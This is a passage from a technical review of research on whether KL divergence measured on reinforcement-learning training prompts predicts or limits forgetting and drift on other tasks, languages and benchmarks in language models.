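Researchers usually look for drift outside the training prompts by comparing benchmark scores before and after training, but a score can change for several reasons. The model may have lost an ability, so that it fails however someone words the question. It may still have the ability but no longer use it by default. It may give the right answer in a format that the grading program rejects. Or its responses may have changed while its answers stayed as good or improved. Restoring a lost ability requires more training, whereas a different prompt may bring back an unused one, and a rejected format may need only a better grader.

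Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often causes forgetting, but this is not evidence about RLHF, because SFT usually has no KL penalty and trains on text that the model did not write.

### When KL and scores disagree

Lambert gives an example of a large change in wording that leaves the answer intact. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name, followed by text about state governors, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built from it, outputs Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. The two models are probably many nats apart on this prompt, but both give the correct answer.

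Suppose a policy learns to open every solution with a sentence that the reference model would write once in a million responses, and then continues as the reference model would. The KL is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats per response. If the opening has no effect on what follows, accuracy does not change.

Suppose a 400-token solution depends on choosing plus or minus at one step. The reference picks the right sign 90% of the time and the policy 10% of the time, and they agree on every other token. The KL is only 1.76 nats per response, or 0.0044 nats per token, but accuracy falls from 90% to 10%.

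Many benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and can make the mismatch between KL and accuracy worse. If training lowers the probability of the right sign from 51% to 49%, the KL is 0.0008 nats for the whole response, yet the model now gets the problem wrong every time. Pinsker's inequality does not rule this out, because it limits changes in the probabilities of sampled answers.

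### Code and mathematics after preference training

Many published scores for preference training come from models trained with DPO. DPO is derived from the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, and its loss includes β and a reference model. But it compares the policy with the reference model only on stored pairs of responses and never samples from the policy, so it is not RL. The evidence consists of test scores and includes no KL measurements for code or mathematics.

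*Fixing It in Post* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three instruction datasets, then ran DPO on each resulting model with the same preference data. Scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, fell by 0.4 to 2.4 points, and scores on the stricter HumanEval+ fell by 2.6 to 3.7. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose for all three models, in one case from 12.3 to 20.9. Each coding loss amounts to only a few problems and could be chance, although all six coding scores fell.

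Losses in mathematics can be larger and depend heavily on the training method. In *LSC-DPO* (2026), which compares several variants of DPO, one model scored 55.0% on the school mathematics test GSM8K after standard DPO but 39.6% after a variant called R-DPO. The two versions differed by less than a point on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The paper's own variant caused no loss on GSM8K relative to the SFT model in either model family tested.

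Performance on other tasks also depends on the preference data. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), models trained on pairs of programs improved mainly at coding, and were weaker at mathematics and instruction following than models trained on general preference data.

Some of the apparent loss in mathematics comes from how answers are graded. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports a clear drop on GSM8K for a Mistral-7B model trained with a version of DPO that leaves out difficult examples. The researchers attribute the drop both to the missing examples, many of which tested mathematical skill, and to GSM8K's requirement that answers follow a particular format. Restoring some of the difficult examples reduced the drop, and a Gemma-2-9B model trained with the same method did not show it.

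An average score can also hide losses on individual tests. *FocalPO* (2025) reports that DPO raised the average score on a set of six tests while lowering the scores on GSM8K and MMLU.

These studies do not show that preference training on chat generally damages code or mathematics. They are also imperfect tests of domains missing from the training data, because general preference datasets often include some code and mathematics. The strongest evidence that RLHF damages other tasks is still InstructGPT's lower performance on translation and reading comprehension, which occurred despite a KL penalty.

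### Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured scores and KL outside the training domain. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 math problems, with no code or general instructions. For RL, they used 140 steps of GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. For SFT, they trained the model to imitate correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, once with its long "thinking" text and once without.

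| Test | Before training | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (recognising made-up content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

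*Percentage accuracy.*

RL on mathematics improved coding by 11 points and left instruction following about the same, while SFT lowered both. The RL model's KL from the original model was 0.084 on MATH500 and 0.019 on IFEval. The SFT model without thinking text had a KL of 0.372 on MATH500 and 0.283 on IFEval.

The RL model was trained without a KL penalty and on no general-instruction prompts, so the objective did not limit its drift on them. Its KL on those prompts was still less than a quarter of its KL on mathematics. This is direct evidence that a policy need not drift further where the objective does not restrain it. In terms of the earlier Fisher comparison, the weight changes that helped with mathematics apparently had less effect on general instructions. However, two averages for one model can't rule out large changes on particular prompts, and they do not cover code.

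Even the smaller figure may represent a substantial change, because it appears to be per token and would then add up to 5.7 nats over a 300-token answer. The IFEval score rose by only 0.8 points, so much of this drift may have been harmless.

Not all of the SFT losses reflect lost knowledge. HaluEval tests whether models can tell factual from made-up content. Guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so a score of 2.3% suggests that the grader could not read many of the answers or that the model did not answer the question as posed. On a writing task, the SFT model filled its response with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" from the reasoning style it had learned to imitate. Huan and colleagues compared the token rankings with the original model's and found that 158 tokens in that response had changed rank, compared with 14 in the RL model's response.

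The comparison does not isolate RL as the cause of the better results, because the SFT run used a learning rate 50 times higher and trained on text from another model. Among the other models in the study, all nine trained with SFT got worse on a group of tests that need little reasoning, while five of the six trained with RL improved. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, got worse, so RL can cause losses too. These models also differed in their training data and starting points.

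### English reasoning and answers in the wrong language

InstructGPT gives early evidence that RLHF can carry over to other languages. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model with both a KL penalty and a pretraining term. They found that it could follow instructions in languages that were very rare in its training data, but often replied in English. They gave examples rather than scores, and did not measure the KL by language.

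RLVR can cause a more complete language switch. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K problems translated into Ukrainian. Accuracy on the Ukrainian test rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, but the share of Ukrainian words in the model's reasoning fell to 0.3%. Most of the switch to English happened between steps 100 and 250, when accuracy rose most sharply.

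Ukrainian was the only language in the training prompts, so a lack of Ukrainian prompts did not cause this drift. The reward depended only on the answer, and the model solved problems more often when it reasoned in English. The paper gives no KL coefficient and measures word shares instead of KL.

Another version, trained with an added reward for using Ukrainian, kept about 82% of its words in Ukrainian and reached 62.5% accuracy. That is better than the original model but worse than the one that switched away from Ukrainian. The model could therefore improve without switching, but this does not prove that the version that switched could still reason well in Ukrainian.

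In other runs, whether the model stopped reasoning in the training language depended on the model and the language. The Llama model kept reasoning in Chinese and Japanese when trained on those languages, while OLMo2-1B, whose pretraining was mostly English, switched away from all five languages tested. Harder problems could also trigger the switch. After Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on Korean GSM8K, 94% of its words were still Korean, but only 14.5% were when the training also included harder problems.

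The shift away from Korean also appeared outside mathematics. On Korean general-knowledge questions, which were not part of the training, the Qwen model trained only on GSM8K used 71.6% Korean words. The version trained with harder math problems used 23.4% but was slightly more accurate (33.4% versus 31.5%), so a developer who measured only accuracy would miss the drift. SFT on translated solutions to the same problems kept the reasoning on Korean math tests at least 94% Korean, although it improved accuracy less. SFT preserved Korean better than RL because its training text contained Korean.

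### Losses on hard mathematics after training in other languages

In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between languages more broadly. They trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters on logic, algorithm and mathematics tasks, mostly in one language at a time. Each run lasted 500 steps without a KL penalty, and they measured accuracy but not KL. The runs described here rewarded correct answers, with a bonus for the right format and for reasoning in English.

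Training on English prompts also improved accuracy in other languages. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy on new examples of the trained tasks rose by 25.9 points in English and by at least 17 points in each of the 13 other languages. On types of tasks not used in training, it rose by 9.1 points in English, 5.9 in Swahili and 9.7 in Korean. Accuracy therefore does not always fall in languages missing from the training prompts.

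The results for hard mathematics were much less uniform. Dobler and colleagues tested the models on MGSM and PolyMath, whose problems were not in the training data. PolyMath has four levels of difficulty. The table shows results in languages other than the one used for training, averaged over all 11 training languages.

| Model | Change on easy mathematics | Hard mathematics before | Hard mathematics after |
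|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +59.9 points | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +49.3 points | 4.2% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.5 points | 38.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.5 points | 39.6% | 21.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | +19.1 points | 25.1% | 23.9% |

Earlier post-training had made Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B much better than their base models at hard problems. The new training removed nearly all of that advantage but barely changed scores on easy problems, so a developer who tested only school mathematics would have missed the loss.

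Including English prompts in training often reduced losses on hard mathematics. Training on English alone caused only small average losses, while training on other languages often caused large ones, even when the model was rewarded for reasoning in English. Training on a mix of all 11 languages, which included fewer English prompts, gave less protection than training on English alone.

The Qwen3 models also became much worse at tasks with English content, such as sorting words and decoding simple ciphers, when trained only in Swahili or Telugu. The training set contained none of these tasks. They kept their performance on the same tasks in the language they were trained in.

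All these losses occurred on kinds of tasks absent from the training, which is consistent with the density-ratio argument. They are strong evidence that RL can cause harmful drift on such tasks, although each setting had only one run and the researchers did not tune the training separately for each model. They are not evidence that the KL on the training prompts remained small, and the large gains on those prompts suggest that the policy had changed on them too. Dobler and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty might reduce the losses but could also limit the gains.

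### Rare prompts and solutions lost during training

Rare facts and unusual requests are harder to study because ordinary benchmarks contain few of them. *FocalPO* reports a drop in MMLU scores, which suggests that preference training can affect factual answers, but MMLU covers standard academic subjects, not obscure facts. An unusual requirement, such as GSM8K's answer format, can lower a score even when the model may still be able to solve the problem.

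Models can also begin to fail on problems much like those in their training set. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, call this "correct-set turnover", because the set of problems a model solves keeps changing as it gains some and loses others. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on image-and-text reasoning problems using GRPO without a KL penalty, and tracked accuracy rather than KL.

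Over 450 steps, the model solved about 500 validation problems at least once, but by the end it got about 190 of them wrong. Some of this apparent loss is due to chance, because a model that solves a problem half the time can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

The researchers therefore also ran 64 attempts at each of 700 validation problems, with both the original and the trained model. Average accuracy rose from 27% to 49%, but accuracy fell on 13% of the problems. On the 55 problems that the original model solved between 30% and 50% of the time, average accuracy rose from 40% to 70%, but accuracy fell on about 12 of them. Small declines may be noise, but accuracy clearly did not improve on every problem.

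With GRPO, such losses can occur even on prompts in the training set. When all the responses to a prompt are correct, they get the same reward, so the reward gives no gradient. Updates from other prompts can still change the model's answer. A KL penalty would add a gradient whenever training sampled the prompt, but it would pull the policy toward the starting model, so it could not be relied on to protect a solution that the starting model did not know.

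Qin and colleagues looked for regression on the training problems by running a version of GRPO that periodically retested problems the model had answered correctly on every attempt. The model got at least one attempt wrong in 269 of 1,275 retests (21%). This probably overstates the forgetting, because a model with an unchanged 97% chance of solving a problem would fail at least once in 22% of retests with eight attempts each, the default in these experiments.

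Better evidence comes from a controlled comparison in which the researchers trained models from the same checkpoint, returning mastered problems to training either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the less the model retained compared with the one that reviewed the problems immediately. In the main experiments, using about 2% of the training prompts for review raised the average score on eight tests from 60.3 to 64.1. This suggests that some of the lost solutions were worth keeping, though the tests do not measure retention alone.

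### Cases with little forgetting

Bai and colleagues found the best-known counter-evidence, "alignment bonuses" in their larger models after RLHF with a KL penalty. They reported benchmark scores, not the KL on those tasks. But size alone does not prevent forgetting. InstructGPT's losses occurred even at 175 billion parameters, and in Dobler and colleagues' experiments Qwen3-8B lost more points on hard mathematics than Qwen3-1.7B, although it also started from a higher score.

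How closely the tasks are related may matter more. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train models on five sequences of related tasks, such as ten kinds of algorithmic puzzle, one task at a time. On average, later training lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by only 2.47 points, even though it no longer used those tasks' prompts. The researchers did not report the KL on earlier tasks.

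They also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients for each pair of the ten puzzle tasks. It averaged 0.345 and was positive for 82% of pairs, so a small step that improves one task usually improves another. This fits the kernel account of helpful side effects and helps explain why the models forgot so little.

The vision-language models in *RL Forgets!* forgot far more when trained without a penalty, but their tasks had less in common and the full sequence lasted 2,700 steps instead of 500. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

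*Beyond Forgetting* also tested a penalty on divergence from the policy before each new task. The penalty reduced forgetting of earlier tasks, which raised the final average by 5.4 points, but it also weakened learning of new tasks, which lowered the average by 5.0 points. Including a small gain from better performance on tasks before the model was trained on them, the net improvement was 1.1 points.

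### Recovering skills that seem lost

A model that scores low on a task after training may still be able to do it. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) tested whether changing only the prompt could recover apparently forgotten skills. They suggested that fine-tuning mainly changes which task a model infers from a prompt, so a prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data should make the model more likely to use its older skill.

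Rewording prompts or translating them into other languages partly restored models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had reduced, and their reasoning ability, which fine-tuning on code had reduced. In chatbots such as ChatGPT, translation also brought back some harmful answers that safety training had suppressed. These results mainly concern supervised training, and the experiments did not test a KL penalty.

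The same test would help explain the losses found after RL. If Qwen3-8B solved the hard problems again when given a different prompt, the new training would have changed its default approach without removing the skill. If it failed under many wordings and over many attempts, it would be more likely to have lost the ability. In both cases, a user who asked the original question would get a worse answer.

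## Whether KL on the training task still predicts forgetting

Harmful drift outside the training prompts does happen, but a developer might be able to predict it from the KL on the training prompts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the KL on a new task often predicted how much a model forgot of older, unrelated tasks, although the calculation used no prompts from those tasks. This "empirical forgetting law", as they call it, is the most serious challenge to the view that a small KL on the training prompts reveals little about drift on other prompts.

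Their measure is the forward KL, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{policy})\right]$$

In the notation used so far, the new task is D and each older task is a possible T.

### Digits and clothing

Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a predictor of forgetting in a small image classifier. The network takes a picture and a flag that marks it as a handwritten digit or an item of clothing, then chooses one of ten labels. They pretrained it on 500 pictures of each kind. For digits, any label that matches the digit in being even or odd is correct, so a picture of a 4 can be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. This imitates language tasks, where many responses can be correct.

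The researchers then trained the network further on digits alone, in five ways:

- GRPO, with a reward for any label of the right parity;
- GRPO with a KL penalty (coefficient 0.1);
- SFT with every even digit labelled 0 and every odd digit labelled 1;
- SFT with even digits labelled 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5;
- SFT on "oracle" labels, chosen to change the network's answers as little as possible.

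The researchers varied the learning rate and schedule to get about 500 runs per method, counting checkpoints saved during training. For each run, they compared the KL on digits with the loss of accuracy on clothing. RL and SFT runs lay along the same curve, and a quadratic function of the KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

The further training included no clothing, so the density-ratio bound allows any amount of forgetting. The curve is consistent with that bound because the bound covers every possible network, while the curve describes only the networks these five methods produced.

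The oracle labels test whether KL matters in its own right or merely differs between RL and SFT. Suppose the pretrained network sees a 4 and gives each even label a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%, so it is right 80% of the time. Several different policies would be right every time, at very different distances from this starting point:

| Policy for this picture | Accuracy | Reverse KL from the starting network |
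|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 100% | 1.83 nats |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 100% | 1.14 nats |
| Each even label 20% of the time | 100% | 0.22 nats |

(The table uses reverse KL because the forward KL to a policy that gives some labels zero probability is infinite. A trained network never gives exactly zero.)

The oracle labels keep the network's own preferences among the correct labels. If low KL protects old skills, SFT on these labels should cause less forgetting than RL, even though SFT normally causes more. It did, and it gave the best trade-off between new and old accuracy of all the methods. In another test, the researchers trained a network by SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained network, and it matched the RL network's trade-off. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the target distribution while keeping the training method the same.

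### Other possible predictors

Shenfeld and colleagues tried the same quadratic fit with other measures of change in the small network.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Squared-distance measure (L2) between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Changes in the network's internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
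| Changes in the weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL, which is useful because RLHF programs normally log reverse KL. Distance in weight space was a much worse predictor. Some runs caused no forgetting despite large weight changes, and others caused forgetting with small ones.

One of the weight measures scaled each change by how sensitive the older task was to it, according to the Fisher matrix. Its R² was only 0.58, even though the full Fisher matrix approximates the KL on the older task when changes are small. The changes may have been too large for this approximation, or the calculation may have left out interactions between parameters, as practical versions often do.

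### The result in a language model

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval, MMLU and IFEval. RL improved performance on the new task and barely changed the benchmark scores, whereas models trained with SFT lost old skills as they improved, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

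Here the quadratic fit between KL and forgetting had an R² of 0.71, so its typical prediction error was about 54% of the standard deviation of forgetting across runs, compared with 20% in the digit experiment. The researchers attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They may be right, but some of the scatter could also come from runs with the same KL changing different abilities.

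RL hardly reduced the benchmark scores, so most of the variation in forgetting must come from the SFT runs. The fit is therefore good evidence that a model with a large KL after SFT has forgotten more than one with a small KL after RL, but weaker evidence that KL predicts which of two RL runs caused more forgetting.

None of these language-model RL runs had an explicit KL penalty. Their low KL came from how RL works, and only the digit experiment included penalised runs. The main finding is therefore about KL as a measurement and does not show what happens when a developer raises β.

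The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. On a similarity scale where 1 means unchanged, RL models scored 0.94 and SFT models 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task. This is evidence that RL disturbed the model less on off-distribution text, although the scale measures the similarity of representations, not responses.

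Shenfeld and colleagues state several limits. They cannot explain how a larger KL on the new task disrupts old knowledge. They tested toy networks and language models of moderate size, so the relationship between KL and forgetting may differ in frontier models or in more varied kinds of generation. They also did not study RL methods that keep collecting new data but train partly on responses from older versions of the policy.

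### Why on-policy training tends to keep the KL low

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own responses and can lower the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately by comparing four methods on the chemistry task. GRPO does both, while a simpler RL method reinforces the model's correct responses and ignores the rest. SFT imitates correct responses from elsewhere, and SimPO compares stored correct and incorrect responses. The two RL methods, which sample from the current policy, reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL and less forgetting than the other two. Lowering the probability of wrong responses made little difference.

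The digit example shows why sampling matters. If the network gives all even labels the same probability and every one earns the same reward, the RL reward does not favor 0 over 8. SFT on the label 0 shifts probability toward 0, which the task does not require. More generally, sampling from a policy and keeping only the correct responses gives a distribution that is always correct, and no other such distribution has a smaller reverse KL from the policy. If the policy is right with probability *p*, this KL is −ln *p*, or 0.22 nats when *p* is 0.8.

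Shenfeld and colleagues extend this to a theorem. They treat policy-gradient training as repeatedly finding the closest always-correct distribution and then fitting the policy to it. Under certain conditions, this converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, without any KL penalty.

The theorem requires the available policies to form an exponential family, which neural networks generally do not, as the researchers acknowledge. Each fit must also be exact, or the errors must have a finite sum. Ordinary gradient steps do not necessarily meet this condition. If a model has a separate logit for each answer and gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, one exact policy-gradient step raises the first logit twice as much as the second. The odds between them then rise above two to one, while the closest policy would keep them unchanged. The theorem also covers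 only responses to the new task. It helps explain why the KL there is small, but the link between that KL and forgetting on older tasks is still empirical.

Sampling from the current policy does not always prevent forgetting. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which a model writes its own responses and then learns to match, at every token, a copy of itself that also sees extra information, such as a correct solution. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO with a frozen teacher scored 56.4% on mathematics after the first stage, against 44.7% for GRPO, but had dropped to 34.4% by the end of training. Its final score on tool use was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model. GRPO, without a KL penalty, finished above the original model in every category.

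Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training target. For any given success rate, the policy closest to the original keeps the original relative probabilities among correct responses and among wrong ones. A teacher that has seen a particular solution may shift probability toward responses with that solution's wording or format. They prove that this shift adds KL beyond the minimum needed for the same success rate. They assume the KL-forgetting law to conclude that the shift also adds forgetting, so their proof is not independent support for the law. In the main setup, they also used a learning rate ten times higher for SDPO than for GRPO, which could account for part of the forgetting.

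### A weaker correlation in a second study

*Retaining by Doing* also compares RL with SFT, on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), academic questions (MMLU), or Countdown, which involves combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. They measured the average drop in accuracy on the other two tasks, along with competition mathematics and two safety tests.

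The researchers used two kinds of SFT. One imitated correct responses from Llama 3.3 70B, and the other, Self-SFT, used correct responses the model itself had generated before training. For the two smallest models, the researchers also estimated the forward KL on the training task.

| Model | Method | IFEval: KL | IFEval: drop | MMLU: KL | MMLU: drop | Countdown: KL | Countdown: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
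| Llama 1B | Self-SFT | 52.4 | 6.9 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama 1B | SFT | 61.1 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama 1B | GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Self-SFT | 25.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT | 47.8 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | GRPO | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

*Each pair of columns shows the KL on the task used for training and the average drop, in percentage points, on other tasks. A negative drop is an improvement.*

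GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest drop in all six comparisons, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But across all 18 results, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, which is not directly comparable with their R² of 0.71. Squaring the correlation gives 0.27, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

Within the SFT runs, KL predicted forgetting poorly. The version with the higher KL also forgot more in only two of the six comparisons between SFT and Self-SFT. Forgetting did not rise with KL across the six GRPO runs either. Llama's run on Countdown had by far the largest KL of the six, and its scores on other tasks improved slightly. The drops in the GRPO runs were all small, though, so chance could explain their order.

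That Llama run had a KL of 70.6 and gained 0.6 points on other tasks, while Qwen's Self-SFT run on MMLU had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points. A developer who treated a low KL as safe and a high KL as alarming would have misjudged both runs.

This contrast is weaker evidence about KL than it looks, because the runs used different models, tasks and training methods. The KL values appear to be totals for whole responses, so longer responses would tend to have larger ones, and the very high values all come from Countdown. Each estimate also used only 100 examples. The run that combined a small KL with substantial forgetting used SFT, and no RL run in the table showed the same combination.

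Like Shenfeld and colleagues, the researchers attribute RL's advantage mainly to training on the model's own current responses. They found that SFT caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new training responses at the start of each pass through the data. This result supports their explanation whether or not KL accurately measures forgetting.

### The test of β in *Retaining by Doing*

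GRPO in these experiments normally used a KL penalty with β = 0.05, so the penalty might have been preventing forgetting. The researchers tested this by running GRPO again with β = 0. The trade-off between new learning and forgetting was similar with and without the penalty, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. They conclude that KL regularisation does not explain RL's resistance to forgetting.

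The experiment supports that conclusion, but it is a weak test of how well a penalty can reduce forgetting, because there was little forgetting to prevent. Apart from the Llama models on IFEval, penalised GRPO lost less than one point on other tasks, and the runs without a penalty did about as well. On IFEval, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 3.4 points with the penalty, the largest drop of any GRPO run, so the exception occurred where a penalty could have made the most difference.

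This also helps reconcile the result with the experiments of Luo and colleagues, in which a penalty reduced much larger losses. Their tasks were much less alike, and their training was longer. A penalty may make no visible difference when RL causes little forgetting, but still reduce forgetting when RL causes a lot of it.

*Retaining by Doing* says that larger models and datasets still need testing, and that no established theory yet explains why on-policy data reduces forgetting.

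### A larger KL with less forgetting

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case in which KL wrongly predicted which of two models would forget more. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued training that model with RL and no KL penalty. The RL model ended with a larger KL from the original model than the SFT model had, but kept more of its earlier abilities.

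To explain this, they looked at the model's attention heads, which pass information between tokens. They searched for a circuit, a set of heads that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. The original model's circuit had 297 heads, slightly more than half of all its heads. About 68% of them were still in the RL model's circuit, compared with 52% for the SFT model. The researchers suggest that RL changed the outputs more than SFT did but left more of the underlying computation in place.

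A model's outputs can change in this way while its abilities stay the same, because KL also rises with harmless changes of wording. But the study is not a clean counterexample to *RL's Razor*. According to its methods section, Rojas Nunez and colleagues computed the KL on the older tasks used to test retention, not on the new task. They give no KL values, so the size of the difference is unknown. RL also started from the SFT model, so the study compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

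The circuit evidence is also indirect. The researchers found the circuits using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task. Preserving the attention heads in those circuits does not necessarily preserve the ones the model uses for code or common-sense questions. The researchers stress that they studied one model, a narrow set of tasks and only attention heads.

### A theory of old and new behaviour

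Some theoretical work treats old and new behaviour as two humps in a single distribution. *Retaining by Doing* simulates this with bell curves in place of language-model responses. When the starting policy had only one hump, the SFT-like method forgot slightly less than the RL-like one. When it had two, one for old knowledge and one that could move to the new task, the RL-like method kept the old hump almost intact. But even the RL-like method began to forget when the new target was far from the starting policy.

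In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) formalize the two-hump picture and prove theorems about it. They distinguish two kinds of forgetting. The policy can become less and less likely to produce the old behaviour until it stops entirely, or it can keep producing the behaviour in a distorted form.

Let *s* be the share of the policy's probability on the old behaviour. When SFT uses only new data and the old and new behaviours do not overlap, its loss is −ln(1 − *s*) plus a term that does not depend on *s*. The loss is lowest at *s* = 0, so training removes the old behaviour even if the policy already represents it perfectly. The same happens when the behaviours overlap.

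The RL-like method minimises the reverse KL from the policy to a target distribution that contains both the old and new behaviours. Its best solution gives the old behaviour the same share of probability as the target does. The method also barely distorts the old behaviour's hump in the distribution if the two humps are well separated, because the upper limit on the distorting force contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the humps' centres in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at a distance of 2 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8.

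The main theorems' assumptions matter more here than their results. The theorems assume two bell curves with the same spread and a target that explicitly keeps the old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that KL-penalised RL can have such a target, but their example uses a reward that increases whenever the old behaviour is under-represented. A reward model for chat has no term that does this for Finnish or code.

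Like the formulas of Korbak and colleagues, the model has no prompts, and its KL covers old and new behaviour together. The theory therefore helps explain how RL can add a new kind of response while keeping other responses to the same prompts, but it does not address what happens on different prompts.

Even in this setting, a KL penalty guarantees little. For one method with a KL penalty and overlapping humps, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that the old behaviour disappears entirely unless the coefficient exceeds a threshold. For another, with no overlap, the best policy always keeps some of the old behaviour, though perhaps very little. If the reference divides its probability equally between the old and new behaviours, the new one earns one more point of reward, and the coefficient is 0.05, the old behaviour's share falls to about two in a billion. The researchers leave language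 models with richer kinds of behaviour to future work.

### Why a strong correlation may not carry over

KL on the training task can predict forgetting well because the same weight changes cause both. As the earlier Fisher comparison suggested, KL on D and KL on T rise together when runs differ mainly in how far they move the weights along similar directions. Forgetting usually rises with them. Weight distance is a worse predictor because weights can move without changing any answers.

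In the digit experiment, the relationship between KL and forgetting held across several ways of labelling the digits. The ratio of the effect on clothing to the effect on digits must therefore have been roughly the same for each weight change. But nothing guarantees that ratio for a different model or training task.

In the earlier one-parameter model, all runs lie on one curve, on which a KL of 0.005 nats on the training prompt corresponds to 0.24 nats on the other prompt. Suppose a developer trains instead on a less sensitive prompt, where the logit is only 0.25*w*. These runs also lie on one curve, but a KL of 0.005 nats on the new training prompt means that *w* is 0.8 instead of 0.2. The other prompt's KL is then 0.68 nats, and its probability of "yes" is 99.8% instead of 83%. KL on the training prompt predicts drift perfectly within each set of runs, but a curve fitted to the first set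 would badly underestimate the drift in the second.

The table from *Retaining by Doing* shows a similar pattern. The correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52 across all 18 results, but 0.75 among the six runs trained on IFEval and 0.90 among the six trained on MMLU and the six trained on Countdown. Much of the within-task correlation comes from the gap between GRPO and SFT, and six runs per task is a very small sample. Still, KL tracked forgetting much better within a training task than across tasks, where the same KL came with different amounts of forgetting.

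Huan and colleagues' measurements support the same conclusion. Their RL model's KL on general instructions was 23% of its KL on mathematics. For their SFT model without thinking text, the ratio was 76%, although both models started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same math problems.

A single run can also improve performance on one outside task and reduce it on another. After Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with SDPO and a frozen teacher, its score on tool use rose from 48.9% to 52.1%, while its score on logic puzzles fell from 81.6% to 74.5%. The run had a single KL on mathematics, which cannot by itself explain why one score rose and the other fell. In their experiments, scores tended to fall most on tasks at an intermediate distance from the training data, measured by text embeddings. Scores on very similar and very distant tasks mostly improved.

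A developer could therefore correctly predict the average loss over a set of benchmarks, such as the six that Shenfeld and colleagues used, and still miss serious damage to one language or skill.

### Predicting, bounding and controlling

Three different claims each need their own evidence: that KL on the training prompts predicts forgetting, that it bounds forgetting, and that a developer can control forgetting by penalising this KL.

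A correlation is a reasonable start for prediction, but the R² values of 0.96 and 0.71 only measure how well a curve fits the runs that produced it. A stricter test would fit the curve on some training tasks and predict forgetting on others, or fit it on one model and predict forgetting on another. The digit experiment comes closest to this, since the curves for two different SFT labellings coincided. More modestly, a developer who often trains the same model on similar data could measure KL and benchmark losses in a few runs, then use the relationship to decide which later runs need closer testing.

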